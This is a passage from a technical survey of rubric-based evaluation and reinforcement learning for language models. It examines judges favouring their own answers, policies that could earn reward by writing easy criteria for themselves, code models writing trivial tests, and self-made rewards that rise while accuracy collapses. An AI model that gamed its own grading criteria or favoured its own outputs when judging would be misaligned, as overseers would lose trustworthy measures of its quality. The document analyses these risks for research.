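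The study also compared rubrics with other ways of judging, using only the open models to save money. Self-preference was much stronger when judges picked the better of two answers, possibly because a judge recognises its own work more easily beside another model's. Rubrics produced about as much self-preference as asking directly for an overall score. Judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than judging all the criteria at once.

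A majority vote among judges, using the largest model from each family, was at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased, but some bias remained. Discarding criteria on which the judges often disagreed reduced the bias further.

### Medical criteria

Most rubrics contain criteria that no program can check. HealthBench has 48,562 of them, written by physicians for 5,000 medical conversations. For these, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference and measured how far each judge's scores differed from it, after correcting for that judge's overall leniency.

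Gemma 3 4B showed the largest shift, giving itself almost 11 extra points out of 100. GPT-5 gave itself 4 to 5 extra points, enough to change the order of the leading models. But five of the twelve judges scored themselves slightly below the reference. Six of the other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so some of its bonus is probably because a weak model's answers are generally hard to mark. GPT-5's bonus is harder to explain that way, because nine of the other eleven judges scored it too low.

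Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria, which take points away for bad content, and on some topics, including communication and emergency referrals. It was comparatively weak on criteria about following instructions. This suggests that bias in writing a rubric and bias in grading with it could reinforce each other. A model that writes "communicates clearly" rather than "gives the dose in milligrams" leaves more room to grade its own answers generously.

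Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then saw all eight answers in random order without names, scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them. For each answer,

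rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own author

On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed those same answers, out of a possible seven. Because both placements are of the same answers, writing well does not by itself produce a gap. All eight judges showed the bias, from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

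Win rates would have given a different picture. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above only 19% of its rivals, but it still favoured itself, because the other judges ranked its answers even lower. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of its rivals, but the other judges also placed it about second. Opus 5's bias of 0.97 is therefore almost as large as it could have been, and ranks can't show whether it is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol.

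When the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, the bias was 1.26 positions. They chose the same best answer with and without criteria 87% of the time. Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design isn't an effective way to control self-preference, but their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The criteria were five broad headings rather than specific requirements, and the judges were told that the ranking didn't have to follow the scores. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, probably because it marks all answers strictly, but ranked them 2.2 positions higher.

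Naming the author of each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 positions, so judges seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses. The physicians' review is incomplete, so the comparison is only with other models. If the physicians agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about its answers, part of its bias would count as good judgement.

### How authorship could help a model

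In both studies, people chose the criteria, which were the same for every model. The results therefore measure self-preference but provide no evidence about authorship bias, which could arise in at least two ways.

A model's rubric might favour its own answers because both reflect the same habits. A model that usually opens with a summary, adds a caveat and ends with a question may treat these as marks of a good answer and write criteria for them, which its own answers will then meet. The GER-Eval finding that rubrics from one model resemble each other more than they resemble other models' rubrics fits this explanation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* takes the finding as a reason not to write rubrics with one model and apply them to all. But distinctive criteria don't necessarily favour the model that wrote them. If a model demands citations in every rubric but seldom provides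 any, its own rubrics would lower its scores.

The other way a model's rubric can favour its own answers is by omitting what the model doesn't know. A model that doesn't know about the heat-resistant toxin in old rice won't mention it in an answer or require it in a rubric, so its answer loses no points for the omission and a rival gets no credit for explaining the toxin. Omissions can also hide errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates a case in which a factual error goes unpenalised because the rubric lacks an essential criterion. Gaps are likely, since Zhang and colleagues found that even leading models struggle to write valid criteria on their own. But they would produce authorship bias only if the gaps in a model's rubrics matched those in its own answers more closely than those in other models' answers.

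In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a rubric author's knowledge limits its rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long research reports. They argue that a "closed-book" rubric, written from memory, can miss evidence and subtle errors, so their rubric author reads search results first. To test this, they trained the same starting model for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed criteria.

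| Benchmark | Before this training | One general prompt for all questions | Closed-book rubrics | Search-based rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 73.4 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| HealthBench | 37.5 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
| ResearchQA | 68.6 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.4 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Average | 54.7 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 56.7 |

Models trained with closed-book and search-based rubrics differ by only 1.1 points on average, but the difference varies by benchmark. The model trained with closed-book rubrics did slightly better on ScholarQA, which tests scientific literature reviews and so resembles the training questions. On the other three benchmarks, training with closed-book rubrics left the model worse than it started. Search-based rubrics prevented most of this loss, and the difference was largest on medical questions, at 3.1 points.

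GPT-4.1 was the main rubric writer in this project, while the policy was based on Qwen3-8B. The experiment therefore shows the harm done when the rubric writer lacks knowledge, not that a model's rubrics favour its own answers. When one model writes both the rubric and the answer from memory, both depend on the same knowledge. Shao and colleagues make the rubric less dependent on that knowledge by giving the model that writes it search results and several of the policy's answers to compare.

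### How to test for authorship bias

A direct test needs two models, A and B, that each write rubrics and answers for the same prompts. A third model judges all the answers under both sets of rubrics. The numbers below are invented.

| | A's answers | B's answers | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's rubrics | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| B's rubrics | 72 | 78 | −6 |

Writing S(A, B) for the score that A's rubrics give B's answers, the authorship effect is

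[S(A, A) − S(A, B)] − [S(B, A) − S(B, B)] = 10 − (−6) = 16

Changing who writes the rubrics moves the gap between the models by 16 points and changes which one wins. Easy rubrics can't produce this effect by themselves, because adding 5 points to both scores in a row leaves A's lead unchanged. Better answers from A can't either, because they raise A's score in both rows. A judge that favours A's style equally under both rubrics also raises A's score in both rows. But a judge's self-preference depends on the kind of criterion, so the judge should come from a different model family from both A and B.

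The 16 points combine A's advantage under its own rubrics with B's advantage under its own. A reference rubric written by experts can separate the two. If the experts' rubric puts A ahead by 2 points, A's rubrics add 8 points to its lead and B's take away 8. If it puts A ahead by 10, A's rubrics add nothing to its lead and B's take away all 16.

A model may deserve the advantage it gets from its own rubric. If A knows about the toxin, it will probably explain it in answers and require it in rubrics, and a doctor would approve of both. The crossed scores would show that A gains from its own rubric, but someone would have to read the criteria to judge whether it should. A fair test would also need rubrics written before their author had seen any answers, and hard enough for the models' scores to differ. If both models scored 98 under an easy rubric, the scores wouldn't show a bias even if it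 were real.

### Experiments that come close

No one appears to have published this test with rubrics. The ratios and rank shifts from the judging studies don't measure authorship bias, because the models in those studies didn't choose the criteria. Authorship bias could be larger than self-preference, close to zero, or negative.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, October 2026) effectively ran half of the test by varying only which model wrote the rubrics. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote all the answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged them, so no rubric was used to grade answers from the model that wrote it.

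Their method is useful anyway. They had GPT-5.6 Terra edit each answer as little as possible so that it met every criterion in the model-written rubric, then checked it against the physicians' rubric. The measure is

transfer = net number of expert criteria gained / number of expert criteria missed before the edit

Edits that made answers fail the model-written criteria substantially lowered their scores on the experts' criteria. But editing answers to satisfy Qwen's rubrics did not improve their expert scores, and editing them to satisfy Opus 5's rubrics improved those scores only slightly. So a model whose habits happened to match such a rubric could gain points without giving better medical advice. The missing half of the experiment would show whether Qwen's own habits match Qwen's rubrics.

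Tkachenko and colleagues may already have the data for a partial answer. They ranked eight models under both GPT-5.1's rubrics and experts' rubrics: two GPT-5.2 models, two Claude models and four Gemini models. If the GPT-5.2 models did systematically better under GPT-5.1's rubrics than under the experts', that would suggest a family advantage. The correlations they report can't show whether this happened, because they are averaged over tasks and include all eight models. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, was also an OpenAI model.

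For *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) collected 282 questions about pancreatic cancer from a patient helpline and developed rubrics with oncology fellows, who are doctors in specialist training. GPT-5 wrote a second set of rubrics from the same guidelines and sample answers. Twenty-two models, including GPT-5, were then scored under both sets.

Models scored an average of 17.9 points higher under GPT-5's rubrics than under the doctors', and their ranking stayed broadly similar. This shows that GPT-5's rubrics were easier, but not that they favoured its own answers. A larger increase for GPT-5 than for the other models would suggest favouritism, but even that difference would be hard to interpret. GPT-5 already scored 78.4% under the doctors' rubrics, so it had less room to rise than the weaker models. It also judged every answer. And because only one model wrote rubrics, an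 extra gain for GPT-5 could mean that it does well on rubrics written by any model.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) varied which model wrote the rubric and kept the judge fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pairs from HPDv3, a collection of human preferences between images. It agreed with people 75.9% of the time without a rubric, 77.5% with one from Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with one from GPT-5 and 79.2% with its own. A judge may therefore work slightly better with criteria it wrote itself, but the experiment doesn't test whether a rubric favours the outputs of the model that wrote it.

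The closest match comes from research on test questions. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for translation. All three models translated all the texts, and a separate translation-quality metric scored the results. As in the crossed test, the same models wrote the test material and were tested on it, and the judge was independent.

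In translation into English from four less common languages, including Bemba and Aymara, each model ranked slightly higher on texts it had written than on the other models' texts. The advantage was 0.12 places for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude, in a ranking of three. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantages grew to 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55. Writing the texts was therefore enough to help each model, but most of Claude's advantage appeared only when it also judged the translations.

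The advantage almost disappeared when the models wrote their texts in English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to fluency, arguing that in a language it writes poorly, a model uses a narrow set of phrases, which it can translate more easily than other models can. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara were badly repetitive. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias for all three models. In a separate test with chat prompts, the bias was again much smaller in English and Korean than in Bemba and Aymara, although GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher in English.

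Someone who writes a question can avoid difficult material, whereas a rubric author has to work with the user's prompt and can only leave requirements out. Because of this difference, the fact that most rubrics are in English may not mean that authorship bias is small.

In a side experiment that bears on those omissions, Xu and colleagues found that a model translated its own text better if it had written a reference translation along with the text. Gemini's error score on Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The model seems to have avoided writing sentences it couldn't translate. Some rubric prompts, such as the one in *Support Vector Rubrics*, similarly tell the rubric writer to outline a strong answer before writing any criteria. This could steer it towards requirements it already knows how to meet, but nobody seems to have tested this.

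*Silencer* (2025), another study of model-written benchmarks, considers separately who wrote the questions and who wrote the answer key. It also found that some models tend to score too low on these benchmarks. Comparing A's score under its own rubric with its score under an expert's could therefore mislead in either direction, which is a good reason to include B's rubrics too.

### Finding an independent judge

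The crossed test needs a judge that is independent of both models. A different name or developer doesn't guarantee this, because models are often trained on each other's output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge may inflate a student model's scores when the judge, or a related model, generated the student's training data. According to Pombal and colleagues, the study found that judges can favour models trained on data the judges had generated.

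The same problem could affect rubric authorship. A student model that learned its habits from a teacher model might score well under the teacher's rubrics, even though the two have different names and sizes. An experiment that used the teacher's rubrics as a neutral comparison would then underestimate how much the student's rubrics favour its own answers, because the teacher's rubrics would favour them too.

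In the main version of DR Tulu, GPT-5 wrote the sample reports for the first stage of training, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. The policy started from a Qwen model, but the other three models all came from OpenAI.

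## Does a policy rewarded by its own criteria learn to write easy ones?

A policy rewarded for meeting its own criteria can raise its reward by writing easier ones. Yu and colleagues trained a model under almost exactly this incentive. Its rubrics became less useful to a separate judge, but the results don't show that they became easier to meet. Nobody seems to have published a clear case of a policy learning to write easier criteria.

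### Why easy criteria pay

Suppose a policy writes a rubric and then an answer, and its reward is the answer's score under that rubric. Some of its rubrics are easy, and its answers score 0.95 on them on average. The rest are hard, and its answers score 0.40. If the policy writes an easy rubric with probability p, its expected reward is

0.95p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 + 0.55p

which rises with p. A policy that starts at p = 0.5 gets 0.675 on average. By writing only easy rubrics it can get 0.95, with answers no better than before.

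GRPO pushes the policy toward writing easy rubrics. Suppose that in a group of eight outputs, four have easy rubrics and score 0.95, the average for easy rubrics, and four have hard rubrics and score 0.40, the average for hard ones. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.275, so the outputs with easy rubrics have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, and training makes easy rubrics more likely.

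The policy has to write some easy rubrics before GRPO can reinforce them. If each rubric has a 1% chance of being easy, about 92% of groups of eight contain no easy ones. Models may start with a higher rate, though. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let people and models choose their own goals, and most of the models favored easy goals more strongly than people did. That task didn't involve rubrics, but it suggests that models could have some preference for easy standards before any training on rubrics.

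A hard rubric may well lead to a better answer, because the policy reads the rubric before answering. But this improvement increases the reward only if it raises the score under the same hard rubric. In the example, the average score under hard rubrics would have to rise from 0.40 to more than 0.95 for them to yield a higher reward than easy ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes a similar argument about ordinary rubric training, where the policy doesn't choose the criteria. The policy's expected reward is the weighted average of its chances of meeting each criterion, so the reward for meeting a criterion depends on its weight, not its difficulty. In the paper's medical example, a reminder to stay hydrated earns as much reward as a correct decision about how urgently the patient needs care, which takes clinical reasoning that the policy doesn't reliably have. The policy can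 therefore neglect the hard criterion and still get the easy points, and if it also writes the rubric, it can remove the hard criterion altogether.

The paper describes this as an argument about the objective, not a proof that training will converge on writing easy criteria. The calculation with p doesn't prove that either.

### When the difficulty cancels out

The incentive to write easy criteria disappears if all the answers in a group share one rubric, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. As a rough model, the score of answer i is qᵢ + e, where qᵢ is its quality and e is how easy the shared rubric is, so e cancels. If each answer has its own rubric, the score becomes qᵢ + eᵢ, and differences in easiness stay in the advantage.

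The two answers about rice show what can go wrong. Answer A says to throw the rice out and answer B to reheat it. The strict rubric is the original one with four weighted criteria, and the soft one is the easy rubric that both answers meet in full. In a group of just these two answers, the scores and advantages would be:

| | Both under the strict rubric | Both under the soft rubric | A under strict, B under soft |
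|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 (+1) | 1.0 (0) | 0.9 (−1) |
| Answer B | 0.2 (−1) | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (+1) |

Training makes both the dangerous advice and the easy rubric that came with it more likely when each answer has its own rubric. An easy rubric shared by all the answers does less harm because the policy learns nothing from it, as in the groups in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) where every answer met the whole rubric.

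The policy therefore has a direct incentive to write easy criteria only if the outputs being compared have different rubrics and the update applies the answer's score to the words of the rubric as well as to the answer. Many methods don't apply the answer's score to the rubric. Guan and colleagues put rubrics and answers in separate GRPO groups and reward a rubric for valid criteria that distinguish between the current answers. Sheng and colleagues reward a rubric for criteria associated with correct final answers.

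Even then, the rubrics can change as a side effect, because learning to answer alters the same weights the policy uses to write the criteria. In one of Guan and colleagues' runs, the policy wrote rubrics but got no reward for writing them well. It scored 41.6 on HealthBench and 49.9 on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark. When a separate, frozen model of the same size wrote the rubrics, the policy scored 39.5 and 51.7. Drift through the shared weights therefore did no consistent harm. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because the first run kept the full method's checks on criteria, and the frozen-writer baseline matched it only in the policy's model, data and settings.

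### A method with the full incentive

Yu and colleagues' method, Think-with-Rubrics (May 2026), has both features. The rubric r and the answer y for a prompt x form a single output, so its log-probability is a sum of two parts:

log π(r, y | x) = log π(r | x) + log π(y | x, r)

Training multiplies the whole sum by the output's advantage. If an answer scores well under its own rubric, the policy becomes more likely to write both that answer and that rubric. The method samples eight outputs per prompt, each with its own rubric, and compares them using DAPO.

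The reward has three parts:

R = 0.3 R_ref + 0.5 R_self + 0.2 R_format

R_ref is the answer's score under a reference rubric from OpenRubrics, a dataset of synthetic rubrics. R_self is its score under the rubric the policy has just written. Both kinds of rubric divide their criteria into hard rules, such as a word limit, and principles, such as being concise, with hard rules counting twice as much.

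R_format is zero if a program can't extract the rubric and the answer from the output. Otherwise, for a rubric with n criteria,

R_format = max(0, 1 − |n − 10| / 5)

so ten criteria earn the full amount, and five or fifteen earn nothing. This term is Yu and colleagues' safeguard against short lists of trivial criteria. They based the range on OpenRubrics, where 99.6% of rubrics have between 5 and 15 criteria.

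The term controls the number of criteria but not their difficulty, so ten trivial criteria would earn the full format reward. It also doesn't remove the incentive to shorten the list. Suppose the policy writes ten equally weighted criteria and its answer meets nine. Deleting the failed criterion raises R_self from 0.9 to 1, which adds 0.05 to the total reward, while the shorter list subtracts only 0.04. Replacing the failed criterion with a trivial one adds the same 0.05 with no deduction.

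The policy also decides which criteria are hard rules. It could label the requirements it usually meets as hard rules and the ones it usually fails as principles. In practice, weighting the two kinds differently seems to matter little. Counting them equally lowered the average score on two instruction-following benchmarks from 45.2 to 44.6.

### Answers improved, but the rubrics got worse

In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 rubric-and-answer examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained separate versions with reinforcement learning, using only the reference reward, only the self-written reward, or both.

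In the table below, instruction following is the average score on IFEval, IFBench (a harder test of the same kind) and InfoBench, which breaks each instruction into smaller requirements. EvalAgent scores open-ended answers against criteria drawn from expert advice on the web. For the rubric test, a separate Qwen3-8B judge used each model's rubrics to pick the best answers on RewardBench 2. The last two columns show how well each model's answers met its own rubrics.

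| Training | Instruction following | EvalAgent | Judge's accuracy with the model's rubrics | Own rubric met, IFEval | Own rubric met, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.2 | 28.8 | 71.3 | not given | not given |
| Warm-up only | 53.2 | not given | 71.7 | 58.9 | 60.2 |
| Reference reward only | 56.8 | 47.8 | 74.6 | 68.7 | 75.1 |
| Self-written reward only | 57.2 | 43.0 | 68.1 | 69.0 | 75.5 |
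| Both | 57.9 | 50.1 | 73.6 | 69.4 | 77.8 |

Training on the self-written reward alone raised the policy's instruction-following average 4 points above the warm-up, to 57.17, slightly higher than the reference-only model's 56.81. The answers wouldn't have improved if the policy had only made its rubrics easier.

That lead is too small to mean much. It comes entirely from IFBench, where the self-only model scored 25.9% and the reference-only model 23.1%. The reported percentages all fit a test of 294 prompts, on which the difference would be eight prompts. Yu and colleagues ran each setting once and reported no error bars. When they repeated the comparison with a 4-billion-parameter model, the self-only version had a clearer lead, averaging 43.2 on IFEval and IFBench against 39.6 for the reference-only version.

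The self-written reward did less well where the requirements were less explicit. The self-only model scored almost 5 points below the reference-only model on EvalAgent, and 4.33 out of 10 against 4.69 on WildBench, a set of difficult real conversations. It still beat the usual method, in which the policy thinks freely before answering and its reward comes from reference rubrics. That method scored 54.0 on instruction following, 40.0 on EvalAgent and 3.57 on WildBench.

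The self-only model's rubrics got worse during reinforcement learning. The judge was right 68.1% of the time with them, down from 71.7% with rubrics the model wrote before that training. Even the untrained base model wrote more useful rubrics. After the warm-up, accuracy fell by about 7 or 8 points each on factuality, focus and safety, but rose by 4 on mathematics. Reference-only training improved the rubrics, although its reward never scored them directly. A policy that has to satisfy a hidden reference rubric does better if its own rubric lists similar requirements.

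Easy criteria could explain a drop in usefulness, because a criterion that every answer meets doesn't help a judge choose between answers. But irrelevant criteria could explain it too. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the self-only rubrics turned into cues for the model's own writing. A reminder to capitalise every word can help a model that often fails to do so, even if it does little to help a judge choose between other models' answers.

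The comparison with EvalAgent's expert criteria counts somewhat against the idea that the rubrics became trivial. The self-only model wrote 8.5 criteria per task, and 70.4% of them matched an expert criterion, close to the reference-only model's 70.9%. Its rubrics covered 40.5% of the expert criteria, compared with 44.2% for the reference-only model and 31.5% for the base model. If training had filled the rubrics with trivial criteria, fewer should have matched. However, some expert criteria may themselves be easy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the warm-up examples, also judged the matches.

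### Did the policy's own scores inflate?

The consistency scores in the last two columns are the most direct evidence, because they measure the same thing as R_self. After reinforcement learning on the self-written reward alone, the weighted share of the model's own criteria that its answers met rose from about 59% to 69% on IFEval and from 60% to 75% on IFBench.

Yu and colleagues' table only weakly supports their claim that the self-written reward made the model's answers more consistent with its rubrics. The reference-only model got no reward for meeting its own rubric, yet its scores rose to 68.7% and 75.1%, within half a point of the self-only model's.

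This near-tie is also the best evidence against the predicted failure. If the self-written reward had taught the policy to write easy criteria, its scores under its own rubrics should have been clearly higher than those of a model without that incentive. They weren't, and they stayed well below 100%. The self-only model may have written easier rubrics but met them less reliably, so that the two effects cancelled. That seems unlikely on IFEval, where the two models' answers were about equally good.

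Scores under changing rubrics can't fully settle the question, because either easier rubrics or better answers will raise them. Separating the two requires scoring old answers under new rubrics and new answers under old ones. For the self-only model, averaged over the two benchmarks, the known and missing figures are:

| | Rubrics from before training | Rubrics from after training |
|---|---|---|
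| Answers from before training | 59.5 | not measured |
| Answers from after training | not measured | 72.2 |

If the old answers scored about 72 under the new rubrics, easier criteria could explain the whole rise. If they still scored about 59, the answers must have improved, or at least come to match the new rubrics more closely. This test requires only judging existing outputs again, with no further training.

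### Removing the limit on the number of criteria

Yu and colleagues also retrained the model without the count term in R_format, which is the closest they came to letting the predicted failure happen.

| | With count term | Without count term |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval score | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| IFBench score | 24.8 | 25.9 |
| EvalAgent score | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| Criteria per rubric, IFEval | 6.7 | 4.0 |
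| Criteria per rubric, IFBench | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Criteria per rubric, EvalAgent | 8.3 | 4.5 |

The rubrics became much shorter. This made little difference on IFEval and IFBench, where the instructions are explicit, but lowered the score on EvalAgent by 4.5 points. Yu and colleagues found that the policy had merged several requirements into a few coarse criteria.

The policy did write fewer criteria, as the researchers had feared, but there is no sign that these were trivial. Merging requirements normally makes a criterion harder to meet. If an answer meets each of three independent requirements 80% of the time, three separate criteria give an average score of 0.8, while one criterion that demands all three gives 0.8³, or about 0.51. The policy would score higher by dropping the requirements its answers fail and keeping the others separate. Merging would help it only if the judge passed answers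 that met most of a combined criterion, and the paper has no data on this.

In their one example, a request to describe an artwork, the policy wrote 13 criteria with 81% satisfaction when the count term was included, and 2 criteria "with 27% satisfaction" when it wasn't. A single answer can't meet 27% of two criteria, even when one counts double, so the 27% must be either an average over several answers graded on the policy's own rubric or the share of EvalAgent's expert criteria that the answer met. In the first case, the shorter rubric was much harder to satisfy. In the second, the figure doesn't measure how easy the policy's own criteria were.

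A simpler explanation for the short lists is that nothing in the reward encouraged long ones. The base model averages 4.2 criteria on EvalAgent without training, close to the 4.5 in this run. The warm-up examples and the count term may have raised the number, and it may have fallen back once the count term was removed.

The run without the count term also appears to have kept the reference reward. The scores in the "with" column are identical to those of the model trained on both rewards, so this run was presumably a variant of that model. Having to satisfy a reference rubric would have discouraged it from ignoring important requirements. Easy criteria would be most likely to appear in a run with the self-written reward alone and no count term, but nobody has reported one.

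### What came from outside the loop

Yu and colleagues take the self-only result as a sign that models could improve without external annotation. The self-only model had no reference reward, but it still had at least three kinds of outside help.

The first was the warm-up, in which the researchers trained the base model to imitate 5,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash because about 20% of its outputs broke the required format. The examples also showed it what a competent rubric looks like. The warm-up accounted for 7 points of the 10.9-point rise in instruction following between the base model and the self-only model.

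The judge was also a separate model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on verdicts from the 32-billion-parameter version, keeping only those that agreed with the dataset's preference labels. This raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 93.2%. A reliable judge prevents the policy from being rewarded for criteria its answers don't meet, so R_self pushes the policy to write answers that meet them. But the judge can't stop the policy from choosing easy criteria, because it only checks whether an answer meets them.

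The target of ten criteria came from the reference rubrics too, so the self-only model still learned roughly how long a good rubric should be.

The training was also short. It ran for 120 steps of 32 prompts each and gave the best results after about 90 steps, or fewer than 3,000 prompts. The policy may not have had time to learn to write easy criteria. And if the researchers picked the stopping point using benchmark results, they would have discarded any later version whose answers had started to get worse.

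### The nearest cases elsewhere

Some of the closest parallels come from programming, where unit tests serve as the criteria. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that writes both the code and the tests will collude with itself. If it can see its code when writing the tests, it can write trivial ones, and the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests. They don't demonstrate this. Their single-model baseline prevents collusion by hiding the code while the model writes tests, and their own method uses two separate models with opposing rewards.

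Tests did become trivial in a side experiment in the same paper, where Wang and colleagues rewarded the test writer only for valid tests. Normally, half of its reward is for validity and half is for tests that the code fails. With validity alone rewarded, the code model's reward rose without the tests challenging it. The test writer gained nothing from letting the code pass, but simple tests were the most likely to be valid. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of a similar problem if the reward depends only on whether correct programs pass the test.

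A rubric writer could drift in the same way if its reward depended only on whether a checker accepted its criteria. In a human audit of 20 medical prompts, Guan and colleagues found no trivial criteria among 157 when the method screened for validity, and 5 among 192 when it didn't. But their method also rewards criteria that separate the answers and removes those that every answer satisfies, so easy criteria had little chance to accumulate.

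Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) show in *Survive or Collapse* that a self-made reward can rise while real performance falls. They had one model write short Python programs and predict their output. In some runs, its reward for a prediction was the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was right. When a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from 14% to 67%. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%, while the self-agreement reward nearly reached its maximum within about 200 steps.

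This failure differs from writing easy criteria, because the model earned more reward for writing programs that were harder to solve, but it still affects how to read Yu and colleagues' results. When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the faulty programs through, the gap between reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on their validation tests held up until a much larger share got through. Good benchmark scores after a short run are therefore weak evidence that a self-made reward still measures the right thing.

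Among rubric methods, the nearest case is a variant of EvoRubrics, which has almost the same name as Guan and colleagues' method but is separate work. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train a policy and a rubric writer that share a base model but have separate add-on weights. In the variant without reference rubrics, part of the writer's reward is

average of (score after revision − score before revision)

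where the policy revises each answer to fit the new rubric, and the same rubric gives both scores. A criterion that every answer already meets earns nothing here, and neither does one that no revision can meet. The most profitable criterion is one that every first draft misses and every revision meets, such as ending with good wishes for the user's health. The formula therefore discourages criteria that are already easy but favours those that are easy to satisfy on request. Two other terms reward rubrics for spreading the scores out and for covering varied topics.

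The policy's answers improved by an outside standard, the physicians' criteria for the hard part of HealthBench, where its score rose from 23.8% after the warm-up to 34.0%. It got worse on two general tests, falling from 38.8% to 34.5% on FollowBench, which tests instructions with many constraints, and from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10 on the first turn of MT-Bench conversations. But training on the physicians' rubrics lowered both scores further, to 32.5% and 6.0, so the self-written criteria don't seem to be the cause.

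Ding and colleagues think this rubric writer drifted towards safety criteria, not easy ones. On RubricBench, judging with its rubrics was 45.2% accurate on instruction-following pairs and 53.8% accurate on safety pairs, compared with 54.0% and 28.8% with the base model's rubrics. But in their results, the warm-up model already scored 45.2% on instruction following and 57.5% on safety before any reinforcement learning, which suggests an earlier cause.

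## Can verified results keep self-written criteria tied to quality?

A developer can remove the direct incentive to write easy criteria by rewarding the rubric writer for criteria that predict an independently checked result, regardless of the scores those criteria produce. Two methods do this with a model that writes its own rubrics. One raised accuracy on mathematics and science questions by about a point on average, and the other raised success in text-based games by 3 to 9 points. But both methods require a way to check results, and rubrics are most useful for tasks that don't have one.

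Suppose a program can check whether an answer to the rice question tells the user to throw the rice out, and four of the policy's eight answers do. Those four are probably the ones that explain the toxin, so a criterion about the toxin predicts the result and earns the writer a reward. If all eight answers are polite and stay within 50 words, criteria about politeness and length earn nothing, even though the user asked for the word limit.

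### Rewarding criteria that predict correct answers

Sheng and colleagues published RLCER, their method for mathematics problems, in February 2026. Each training step works like this:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers.
2. For each solution, the same policy gets a different prompt with the problem and that solution, and writes 5 to 15 criteria worth between −5 and 5 points.
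3. A frozen outside judge with 4 billion parameters marks the solutions against the criteria.
4. A criterion counts as valid if its marks have a correlation above 0.2 with correctness across the eight solutions, and if the solutions don't all get the same mark.
5. Each solution earns +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a reasoning score between 0 and 1 from the valid criteria.
6. Each rubric earns the fraction of its criteria that are valid, plus 1 for using the right format.

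A wrong solution can earn at most 0 and a correct one always earns at least 1, so a wrong solution can't outscore a correct one even if its reasoning gets good marks. The rubric writer isn't rewarded for high scores. A criterion that all eight solutions meet is invalid and lowers the writer's reward.

The printed formula for validity seems to have a sign error for criteria with negative points. Such a criterion counts as met when the flaw is present, so the test would keep a penalty only if its flaw is more common in correct solutions. The code presumably reverses the sign.

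Before this training began, a stronger model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, also wrote 20,000 solutions and 20,000 rubrics for the policy to imitate, and its verdicts trained the judge. At first Doubao could only write criteria that the solution it was given already met, so Sheng and colleagues changed the prompt to require a rubric on which that solution scores below the midpoint. Because the policy learned from rubrics designed to avoid easy criteria, the validity reward can't be the only explanation if its own rubrics stay demanding.

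### A worked example

One problem in the paper asks how many years after 2013 and before 10000 consist of four consecutive digits in any order, as 2013 does. The answer is 149. Suppose the criterion is "counts the years for every possible first digit", and the eight solutions get these invented marks:

| Solution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
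| Meets the criterion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half the solutions are correct, half meet the criterion, and three of the eight do both. Each row has a standard deviation of 0.5, so

correlation = (3/8 − 1/2 × 1/2) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5

and the criterion is valid. If the judge had failed solution 3, the correlation would be 0.26. If it had also passed solution 6, the correlation would be zero.

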